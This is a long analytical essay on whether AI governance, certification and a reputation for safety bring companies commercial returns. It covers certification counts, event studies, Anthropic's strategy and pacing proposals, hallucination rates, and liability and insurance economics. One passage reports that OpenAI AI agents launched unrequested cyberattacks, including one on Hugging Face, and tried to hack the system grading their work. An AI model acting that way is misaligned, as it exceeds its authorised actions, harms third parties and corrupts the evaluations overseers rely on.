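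In *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 2.9 million patents held by listed Chinese companies for "human-centric" AI, meaning AI designed to support people and respect ethical limits. Companies with more of these patents had less firm-specific risk, which is the share-price volatility that market-wide factors do not explain.

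The effect is very small. The text of the paper gives a coefficient of −0.024, but the results table gives −0.0024. Using the table's figure, a company's first such patent is associated with a fall in firm-specific risk from about 8.5 to 8.3 percent. Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies would hardly notice, since this kind of risk mostly averages out across a portfolio.

The sample Liu and colleagues use to correct for selection is also larger than their described method would produce. Their published average implies that at most 4.5 percent of the 16,461 company-years, or about 740, had any human-centric AI patents. They say they paired each of these with one other company-year, which would give fewer than 1,500 observations, but they report 12,370. In any case, a patent shows what a company invented, and a bank can govern its loan-screening AI well without inventing anything.

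Investors don't seem to reward companies for mentioning regulation either. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026) studied 526 AI announcements by large European companies from 2015 to 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176 percent, or a loss of €17.6 million for a company worth €10 billion. Investors reacted less badly when the company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made the announcement after the release of ChatGPT. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference. But a company can cite a law without doing much to comply with it, so this finding is limited evidence about the value of governance itself.

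### What AI failures cost

Governance could still pay by preventing failures. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) ran an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell afterwards. Prices fell more at small companies than at large ones, and more after recent failures than after older ones. They fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness.

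This ranking affects which failures a company will choose to prevent. Suppose a bank is worth $5 billion, and a publicised accuracy failure would cut its value by 1 percent, or $50 million. The chance of such a failure is 4 percent a year, and better testing would halve it. The testing would save the bank an average of $1 million a year, so it is worth buying at $600,000 a year. Now suppose a fairness failure is equally likely, and testing that costs the same would also halve its chance, but the failure would cut the bank's value by only 0.3 percent. That testing would save an average of $300,000 a year, so a bank that cares only about profit would not buy it, even if the failure would badly harm the applicants it refused.

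AI governance probably saves companies less than Song and colleagues' event study suggests, because they could only study failures that became public. If a bank's model wrongly refuses applicants and they never find out, the bank's share price won't move.

Other failures are too small to affect a large company's share price but still cost it money. Liu and colleagues report that Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided in July 2025 to cut 45 jobs because of a new AI voice bot. A month later it reversed the decision and admitted that it had not fully considered how the change would affect the business. They say the episode raised the bank's costs and annoyed its customers. A proper trial of the voice bot would have been cheap by comparison, and the bank would have benefited even if no outsider had heard about it.

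### Why calculated returns and surveys prove little

Consultants and software vendors often present a formula for the return on AI governance. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) offers a more careful version than most. Its formula adds an AI project's ordinary benefits to the value of the risks the project reduces, then subtracts the expected cost of new risks and the full cost of running the system. The expected cost of each risk is the loss from one incident multiplied by the number of incidents expected per year.

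This is a sensible way to organise a decision, but the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured, so a consultant can defend figures that favour either answer. Suppose a discrimination lawsuit would cost a bank $20 million, and the bank could halve the risk by spending $500,000 a year. If the chance of a lawsuit is 2 percent a year, the bank saves $200,000 a year on average, which is less than it spends. If the chance is 10 percent, it saves $1 million, which is twice what it spends.

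Some published figures measure the return on using AI, not on governing it. Huwyler, for example, cites a Deloitte survey in which the median return on AI investments was around 10 percent and about a third of projects produced little or no gain.

Surveys that ask managers whether responsible AI is worthwhile have another weakness. In an Accenture survey cited by Xiong and colleagues, 80 percent of companies planned to invest more in responsible AI. This figure reflects what managers intend, and perhaps that they expect regulation, but it doesn't show whether the investment will pay off. Surveys about quality certification in the Basque Country require the same caution.

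### How many companies hold an AI certificate

AI certification is still rare. NovelVista, a training company, estimates that about 350 organisations will have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by mid-2026. It adds that ISO keeps no official count, so the true number could be quite different. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 valid certificates for ISO 9001 (quality management), 542,527 for ISO 45001 (workplace health and safety) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). Even if the true number of AI certificates is ten times NovelVista's estimate, there are more than 25 information security certificates for each one.

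There are too few certificates for researchers to learn much yet. If 100 of the 350 organisations were listed companies with clear announcement dates, a share-price study would have a 24 to 71 percent chance of detecting a true gain of half a percent, depending on how much the companies' abnormal returns vary. Studies that use company accounts take longer. The studies of safety and security certificates followed profits for two years after certification, and even a company certified in late 2024 has only just reached that point.

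The largest suppliers were certified early. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covers Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A bank that builds a loan screener on Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, still has to test the screener itself, because Amazon's audit didn't cover it.

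### What buyers, regulators and insurers ask for

Certificates for quality and information security were most valuable where customers required them. Customers may be starting to require certificates for AI too. According to AI CERTs, cloud customers now ask for proof of certification when they take on a supplier, but AI CERTs sells certifications and benefits if companies believe this. A count of the tenders that require ISO/IEC 42001, and of the contracts that certified bidders win, would be much better evidence.

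Regulators will start demanding AI governance later than many companies expected. The EU's AI Act requires documented risk management, data controls and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those that judge people's creditworthiness. Huwyler gives the maximum fine for breaking these rules as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be €60 million for a bank with a turnover of €2 billion. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

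The delay reduces the return on early spending, because complying early doesn't save a bank from fines until regulators can impose them. But if preparing for the AI Act takes 6 to 18 months, as preparing for a certification audit does, a bank with the earlier deadline of December 2027 should start between June 2026 and June 2027. A certificate alone would not show that the bank complies with the Act.

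Insurers could create a return more directly by charging well-governed companies less. Huwyler expects that some insurers may charge more to companies that use a lot of AI, but that alone would discourage the use of AI without encouraging governance. If an insurer adds $200,000 to a bank's premium because it uses AI, better testing won't lower the premium unless the insurer gives a discount to banks that test well. To offer that discount profitably, the insurer needs claims data showing that testing reduces losses, and such data take years to build up. If the insurer instead excluded AI losses from coverage, the bank would bear the full cost of its own failures and have more reason to prevent them.

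### Whether the returns from older certificates carry over

A certificate can win business only if an auditor can check the company and buyers trust the auditor. ISO/IEC 42001 gives auditors requirements to check against, but the system for overseeing them is new. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the additional requirements for AI certifiers, in July 2025, so certifiers had no AI-specific rules for the first 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. According to CEPA, a think tank, the UK's accreditation body approved its first AI certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026.

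Buyers may also struggle to check a certificate. Tesseract Academy, a small advisory firm, collected 9,278 records from the UK accreditation register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its approval. A badly run supplier can therefore buy a cheap certificate from an unaccredited certifier, and buyers who can't tell it from an accredited one have little reason to pay a better supplier more.

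The signal also works only if customers care about it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software may well ask how the supplier tests it, but people who apply for a loan mostly care about the interest rate and whether they will get the money. The sales gains from older certificates are therefore a reasonable guide for companies that sell AI products to other businesses, but a poor one for companies that use AI in their own operations.

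The gains from better operations depend mainly on whether the company can see its mistakes. A factory can count defective parts. A bank can count defaults on the loans its AI approved, but it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it approves a small random sample of borderline applicants. Suppose it lends to 200 people whom the AI would have refused, and 180 of them repay. The AI is then probably turning away profitable customers, and better testing would raise the bank's income as well as help applicants.

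AI governance also pays off only if the company itself bears the losses from the mistakes it could prevent. A bank loses money on bad loans, much as an employer does when workers are injured. When a bank refuses a creditworthy applicant, it loses the interest on the loan, but most of the harm falls on the applicant. The share-price evidence on fairness failures also suggests that companies don't bear most of the harm from them.

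Safety certification seemed to work best where the work was regular enough to write down, and AI work is only partly like that. Deng and colleagues found that toolkits and guidelines often did not fit the particular product, industry or stage of development. A bank whose software supplier updates the model every month can't rely on last year's test results, but it can write down how it will test each update before using it. This is easier for a loan-screening model, which always does the same task, than for a general chatbot that employees use for many different tasks.

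AI certificates are still rare, which is the only condition that clearly favours them at the moment. Early adopters of quality certification seem to have gained the most from it, and with perhaps 350 organisations certified for AI worldwide, a company can still be early in most markets. Cloud computing is an exception. AI CERTs reports that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all announced certificates within four months of each other, so AWS was ahead of the other two only briefly.

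Even where the conditions hold, the older gains don't show how much a company would gain from AI governance. Certified American manufacturers gained 1 to 3 percentage points in return on assets, but a bank typically earns about 1 percent of its assets a year because it holds so many loans. A gain of 1.5 points would more than double the bank's profit, and no plausible improvement in a loan screener could do that.

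### Which companies could gain, and for how long

| Company | Most plausible return | How long it could last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supplier that sells AI products to cautious businesses | Contracts won with a certificate | Until most rivals have one, which took months in cloud computing but could take years in smaller markets |
| A lender or insurer that uses AI for many similar decisions | Fewer expensive mistakes | As long as it uses the system, though competition may pass the savings to customers |
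| A heavy user of AI with poor risk management | Fewer public failures | As long as it keeps up the basic controls |
| A company whose AI mistakes mostly hurt outsiders | Very little, unless the law or its customers make it pay | As long as somebody enforces the rules |

Whether a supplier should get certified depends on how many contracts are at stake. If AI certification costs about $100,000, the average for information security certification, and the supplier keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it needs $500,000 of extra sales to break even. One hospital contract might cover that. A small supplier whose customers have never asked for a certificate should probably spend the money on testing instead, especially since small companies lose more when their AI fails.

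A lender can start with the cheapest tests and stop when they no longer find expensive mistakes. If the first $100,000 of testing reveals that the screener misreads the income of self-employed applicants, it may pay for itself within weeks. The fifth $100,000 of testing will probably find rarer errors. The return from finding mistakes doesn't depend on what competitors do or on whether anyone trusts the auditor, so I expect it to be the most durable of the four.

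Companies that use AI heavily and manage risk poorly have the strongest reason to invest in AI governance, because the first controls remove the most risk. A company that doesn't know which AI systems it runs can start by listing them, naming someone responsible for each and testing the ones that could do serious damage. After that, the evidence gives it much less reason to expect further investment in governance to be profitable.

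The last group will mostly not invest in AI governance until the law requires it. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants loses little when it unfairly rejects good ones, provided enough good candidates remain. Fines or successful lawsuits would give it a reason to spend on governance to avoid the penalty, but only for as long as it expected to be caught.

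## Whether a reputation for safety wins business for AI developers

Companies that use AI can profit from governance that catches expensive mistakes. Some people at frontier developers hope for a larger effect, in which a careful developer attracts so many customers, staff and investors that its rivals have to become careful too. Anthropic, the main example, has presented itself as a safety company from the start and now sells one of the most capable models in the world. Its growth shows that a developer can spend a lot on safety and still succeed. It is much less clear that customers chose Anthropic because of its safety work, and the company's conduct suggests that slowing down while rivals don't costs a developer more than it brings in.

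### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this effect a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the company aims "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the people Anthropic hires join because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates do so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

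Amodei says only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. His stronger claim, about staff, is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce and a company notices when it loses one. But he doesn't name the practices or the rivals that adopted them, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Similar practices at two companies don't show that one copied the other. *Two Anthropics*, a critical blog post, notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble Anthropic's, but adds that large developers under similar regulatory pressure may have developed them independently. Better evidence of copying would be a rival adopting a practice that Anthropic had adopted first, soon after losing job candidates because it lacked that practice.

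Amodei also acknowledges that while a company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### Safety that customers notice

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to summarise patient records. The hospital suffers directly if the model invents an allergy or leaks a record, and it may then change supplier. But if the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, the hospital would not notice. It would notice a safeguard against such help only when the safeguard wrongly blocked a doctor's question about an infectious disease.

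Some safety research makes models both better behaved and better products. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that techniques for making models more helpful, honest and harmless are often "economically valuable". One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer.

Customers push developers to fix visible problems. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of a chief executive who promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day. The post accepts that competition leads to some safety improvements of this kind but argues that nobody should depend on it for others.

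*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. About one in six of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight of the universities' papers. But only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical advice, misinformation or invented facts.

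Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain part of this gap, because a company has little reason to publicise problems with its own products. They may be right, but the universities had no such products to protect and still reached only 6 percent. Developers may also fix invented facts without publishing a paper about it.

### Whether buyers avoid models that guess

If the market rewards any kind of safety, it should reward a model that declines to answer when it would otherwise be guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures this with factual questions on many topics. It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share where the model guessed instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the "hallucination rate".

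The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The overall score covers nine tests of reasoning, coding, knowledge and other abilities. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is calculated from its reported gain over the previous version.

| Model | Developer | Overall score | Hallucination rate |
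| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | 4% |

A model can evidently rank near the top while guessing a lot. Astra and Carbon are two points apart overall, but Astra's guessing rate is more than five times as high. Anthropic's reputation for safety also doesn't correspond to less guessing here, since Opus 5.5 guesses far more often than either Google model.

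Some customers may reasonably prefer a model that guesses. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets 58 right, gets about 5 wrong and declines to answer the other 37. Its score of 54 is roughly the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. If the same rule applies to Opus 5.5, its score of 48 implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones. A student who checks every answer might choose Opus for the 7 extra right answers, but a hospital would probably choose Carbon because 12 more wrong answers could hurt somebody.

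Developers don't seem to treat guessing as a reason to hold back a release. The rate of guessing rose from 4 percent with Google's Argon to 11 percent with Carbon, and from 50 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both new models were more capable overall, so the companies may have accepted more guessing in exchange, or they may have failed to prevent it.

There is some sign that developers face pressure after releasing a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, although the main complaint was that it misunderstood what users wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would make its next models nicer to work with. Guessing less also helps a model's ranking, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's improvement to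 this.

Sales figures would be better evidence than these test results. But Google at first offered both Gemini models only to selected users, so their early sales would be a poor measure of how much buyers value a model that guesses less.

### Anthropic's growth

According to *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's revenue went from zero to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion within three years. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 it had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public.

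But Anthropic also had excellent models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first among 74 models, with an overall score of 65. A company that wanted the most capable model would have chosen Fable 5.2 even if it didn't care about safety.

Prices show no obvious premium for Anthropic's reputation. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same and scores about three points lower. Anthropic's reputation could still attract more customers at that price. Fable is expensive to use, at $26.54 for an average test task compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5 in October, so its customers must value something about it highly, and the simplest explanation is that they value its ability.

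### What delays and safeguards cost

Anthropic's first known delay came before it had any products. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT and gained a head start with the public. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Nobody can say how much revenue the delay cost, but Anthropic has since caught up.

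The next prominent case came in April 2026. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic limited it to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A company that far ahead probably loses less from a two-month delay than one whose rival is about to release an equally good model.

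For the June release, Anthropic relied on safeguards instead of further delay. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics, which happens in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and it admits that they catch some harmless requests.

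Suppose a customer values an answer from the weaker model half as much as one from the stronger model. If safeguards move 5 percent of its sessions to the weaker model, the customer loses 2.5 percent of the value of the service, which is probably too little to make it switch providers. But a company that tests other companies' security might trigger the safeguards in 60 percent of its sessions and lose 30 percent of the value, which would give it a good reason to try a competitor.

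Anthropic reduces this loss by offering some customers a version with fewer restrictions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with its fallback to a weaker model enabled, and it still came first. So safeguards that protect outsiders seem to reduce performance on ordinary work only slightly.

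Other developers have made a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Unlike a delay, a safeguard lets a company start selling straight away.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest conflict with a customer was over the US military's use of its models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

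Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) dates that request to 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

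The refusal seems to have won Anthropic some users. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, a news summary, cites an Axios report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. This suggests that some people will reward a company for protecting outsiders if the issue is simple and widely reported. But downloads aren't sales, and the dispute also gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity. The gain could easily be smaller than the government business that the refusal put at risk.

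Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to follow its mission.

### Character.AI and OpenAI after safety failures

Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, is the best example of a developer that failed after its product hurt people. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits alleging that its chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Some concerned the deaths of underage users. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

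In early December a buyer won the Character.AI platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, roughly 3 percent of what investors once thought the company was worth. The sale still needed court approval, and 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. When it announced the result, Character.AI said that the service would continue and that the buyer would receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

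The lawsuits probably hurt Character.AI, but the public facts don't show that they caused its bankruptcy. The company also had to compete with much larger ones. In any case, the alleged victims were its own users, so their families knew which company to sue, whereas victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon might not know.

The lawsuits also did not make every rival more careful. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta later allowed its own chatbots to produce explicit content in romantic role-play.

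OpenAI kept growing through a serious safety failure. In 2026 a group of its AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei cites the incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier.

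OpenAI's revenue then roughly stopped growing for two months, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026). Some customers may have left because of the incident, but Google and Anthropic also released strong new models that autumn, and either cause could have produced the same revenue figures.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company's willingness to accept a disadvantage its rivals don't share is better evidence of its incentives than its statements about safety. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. According to Atlas Daily, it later rewrote its safety pledge and said it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

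Critics see this as part of a longer retreat. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. Outsiders can't easily check what the leaders said in private, but the change fits the company's strategy, because a developer that has to lead to influence its rivals also loses influence with every delay.

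Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, puts much of the blame on the companies. He argues in the same Atlas Daily report that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Amodei has since asked for such laws. His September essay proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.
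- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone and has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it did not promise to slow down alone. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company pacing itself alone would lose some of that advantage. Using outside evaluators means paying salaries and giving up some secrecy, while slowing down could mean Anthropic loses its lead.

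In November he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

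He has been pessimistic about voluntary restraint for some time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay from January in which he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain. If careful developers reliably won more business than careless ones, a law would be much less necessary.

### Whether pacing rules would favour incumbents

Critics usually reply that Amodei wants rules that would protect his own company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier works as a "moat" around the companies already there. Karpf accepts that unregulated competition is dangerous but doesn't think Amodei should set the rules, because Anthropic is winning the race.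 Noah (2026) likewise calls in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI have not designed.

Compliance costs could favour large companies. Suppose evaluators, tests and audits cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 40 percent for one with sales of $50 million. A law could avoid much of this problem by covering only companies that train the most capable models. A newcomer would then face the full cost only as it approached the frontier.

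Speed limits can protect the leading developer's profits. If one developer is three months ahead of another and both must wait 90 days at the same stage, the leader stays three months ahead, and the follower can no longer overtake it by skipping the tests. But this also removes the follower's reason to skip them, which is the purpose of the rule. Whether the law is regulatory capture or sensible regulation therefore depends on details such as who sets the limits and whether a careful newcomer could still catch up.

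The leaders' support for pacing is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, but Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the September call. They may have backed it because caution is expensive for a company that tries it alone, or because they expected the rules to help them. Either motive is compatible with real concern about safety.

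### How to separate safety from model quality

These cases can't show how much business a reputation for safety wins, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Besides its reputation for safety, Anthropic has a very capable model, and Character.AI had larger competitors as well as a poor safety record.

Anthropic could use its own customers' spending to estimate how much business it loses because of its safeguards. When it adjusts them to block fewer harmless requests, the underlying model stays the same, but security companies should notice a large difference and most other customers almost none. Anthropic could then compare how spending changes in the two groups.

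To measure the benefit of a reputation for safety, researchers need an event that changes the reputation but not the model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good candidate because the company's refusal did not change Claude's capabilities. Researchers could compare the change in Anthropic's paid subscriptions and business contracts with the change at its rivals over the same weeks. They would still have to separate the effect of customers' approval of the refusal from the effect of publicity, perhaps by looking at how sales changed when a developer made the news for another reason.

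An experiment would avoid that problem. A cloud company that sells several developers' models could show a random half of its new business customers an independent safety rating next to each model's price and performance. With about 350 customers in each half, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share who choose the safest model. The company could also show some customers only how often each model guesses, and others only how well its developer tests for catastrophic misuse. Comparing these groups would show whether buyers will pay for safety that protects other people.

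## How much safety a profit-seeking company will buy

A company can earn a good return on safety and still buy far less of it than would be best for everyone. Most certification studies measure an average return, but a company maximizing profit stops spending when the marginal return falls below the cost, as the newspaper stopped hiring fact-checkers after its third.

### A fine return and too little safety

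Suppose a company that sells AI software spends s million dollars on safety. This brings the company 20√s million dollars through extra sales and fewer losses, and brings society as a whole 60√s million, including the company's share. Because of the square root, each additional million spent adds less than the one before.

Company's net gain = 20√s − s

Society's net gain = 60√s − s

The company's net gain is highest when the last million it spends on safety brings in exactly one million. The slope of 20√s is 10/√s, which equals 1 when s is 100. For society, the slope is 30/√s, which equals 1 when s is 900.

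| Safety spending ($ million) | Company's return | Company's net gain | Society's return | Society's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 300 | 275 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 900 | 600 | −300 | 1,800 | 900 |

The company spends $100 million on safety and earns $200 million from it. A researcher who compared it with a similar company that spent nothing would correctly report that safety returned $2 for every dollar. But the next million would earn the company slightly less than a million, so it stops there, even though that million would be worth almost $3 million to society. Spending $900 million instead would turn the company's $100 million gain into a $300 million loss and make everyone else $800 million better off.

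An average return also can't show whether a company has spent more on safety than is best for its profits. The company in the example breaks even at $400 million, so a study would find no net cost, even though the company would make $100 million more by spending a quarter as much.

If benefits grow with the square root of spending, a company that receives a third of the benefit buys only a ninth of the best amount of safety. If they grow with the logarithm of spending instead, it buys roughly a third. Levine's figures for workplace inspections in California suggest that employers and their insurers received 43 to 86 percent of the benefit. With the square-root curve, a company receiving that share would buy between 18 and 74 percent of the best amount of safety. Nobody has measured the share that a frontier developer receives.

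### Why the company receives only part of the benefit

Harm to outsiders, such as wrongly refused loan applicants, is the most familiar reason. A company can also underestimate its own benefit. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that companies may underestimate how much their returns could vary during a boom, and that a calculation based on financial volatility can leave out fines and lawsuits. In the example, a company that made these mistakes would stop before it reached $100 million.

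Some victims have a legal claim but can't prove it. Suppose a medical chatbot causes $10 million of harm through bad advice, but patients can trace only a fifth of that harm to the chatbot, so the company pays $2 million. Courts could in principle make up for this by awarding five times the damages in the cases patients prove. But they would need to know how many cases go unproven, and the company would need enough money to pay.

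Companies can invest too little in safety when buyers can't see it, even if no outsider is at risk. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 for carefully tested software and $70,000 for careless software, but can't tell them apart. Careful software costs $80,000 to make and careless software costs $60,000. If half the suppliers are careful, the hospital offers the average value, $85,000. A careful supplier then makes $5,000 and a careless one makes $25,000, so some suppliers stop testing. Once only a quarter are careful, the hospital offers $77,500 and careful suppliers lose money on every sale. Testing disappears from the market, although it was worth $30,000 to the hospital and cost $20,000.

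A trustworthy certificate could solve the hospital's problem, because the hospital is willing to pay for safety. It would do much less for people who are harmed by the software but never buy it. Customers' demand for safety also depends on what AI companies sell and to whom. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, notes that the ways these companies try to make money can raise or lower that demand.

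### Liability that stops at the company's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. If an accident has probability p and causes harm H, and the company has assets A, then:

Expected harm = p · H

Expected payment = p · (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a start-up has $50 million, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that its AI system causes $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. But the start-up would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, so it expects to pay only $500,000 a year. Better testing would cost $5 million a year and halve the risk. That would save society $10 million a year but save the start-up only $250,000, so the start-up won't pay for the testing. A company with more than $2 billion would, because it would have to pay for all the harm it caused.

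The cap also leaves the start-up almost no reason to limit the damage from an accident, though it still has some reason to make accidents rarer. If an emergency plan could reduce the harm from $2 billion to $200 million, the start-up would save nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

A larger company can pay for more of the harm it causes, but even the largest AI developers could not cover the largest harms. Anthropic's entire February 2026 valuation of $380 billion would have covered only 38 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. In practice Anthropic could have paid even less, because the disaster would have destroyed much of that value.

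Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the start-up had to carry $2 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $20 million a year, and could take $10 million off the premium if the start-up did the testing, which would then be worth buying. But the insurer has to be able to judge the risk, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that AI systems are opaque. They add that many companies depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. They suggest that insurers could pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

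### Market, legal and regulatory incentives

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, discuss what could give a company a larger share of the benefit of safety. Safer systems are worth more on the market, liability law makes the company pay for accidents, and regulators can reward or require care. They first consider a company that is guaranteed to be the first to develop a system, which would invest in safety as far as these incentives make it worthwhile. The more of the harms and benefits to outsiders the incentives pass on to the company, the more it should invest.

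In the worked example, outsiders receive 40√s. If better liability law shifted half of that to the company, its own return would rise from 20√s to 40√s, and it would spend $400 million instead of $100 million, still well short of $900 million.

The three incentives work for different kinds of harm. Customers can punish a chatbot that invents facts, and courts can deal with harm that victims can prove and the company can pay for. The incentive to prevent very large or untraceable harms comes mostly from regulation. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to require some practices by law.

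Askell and colleagues argue that even with these incentives, competition can make companies invest less in safety than they otherwise would. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarises their four proposals for making cooperation more likely: communicating risks and benefits, working together on technical problems, being more open, and creating incentives to meet standards.

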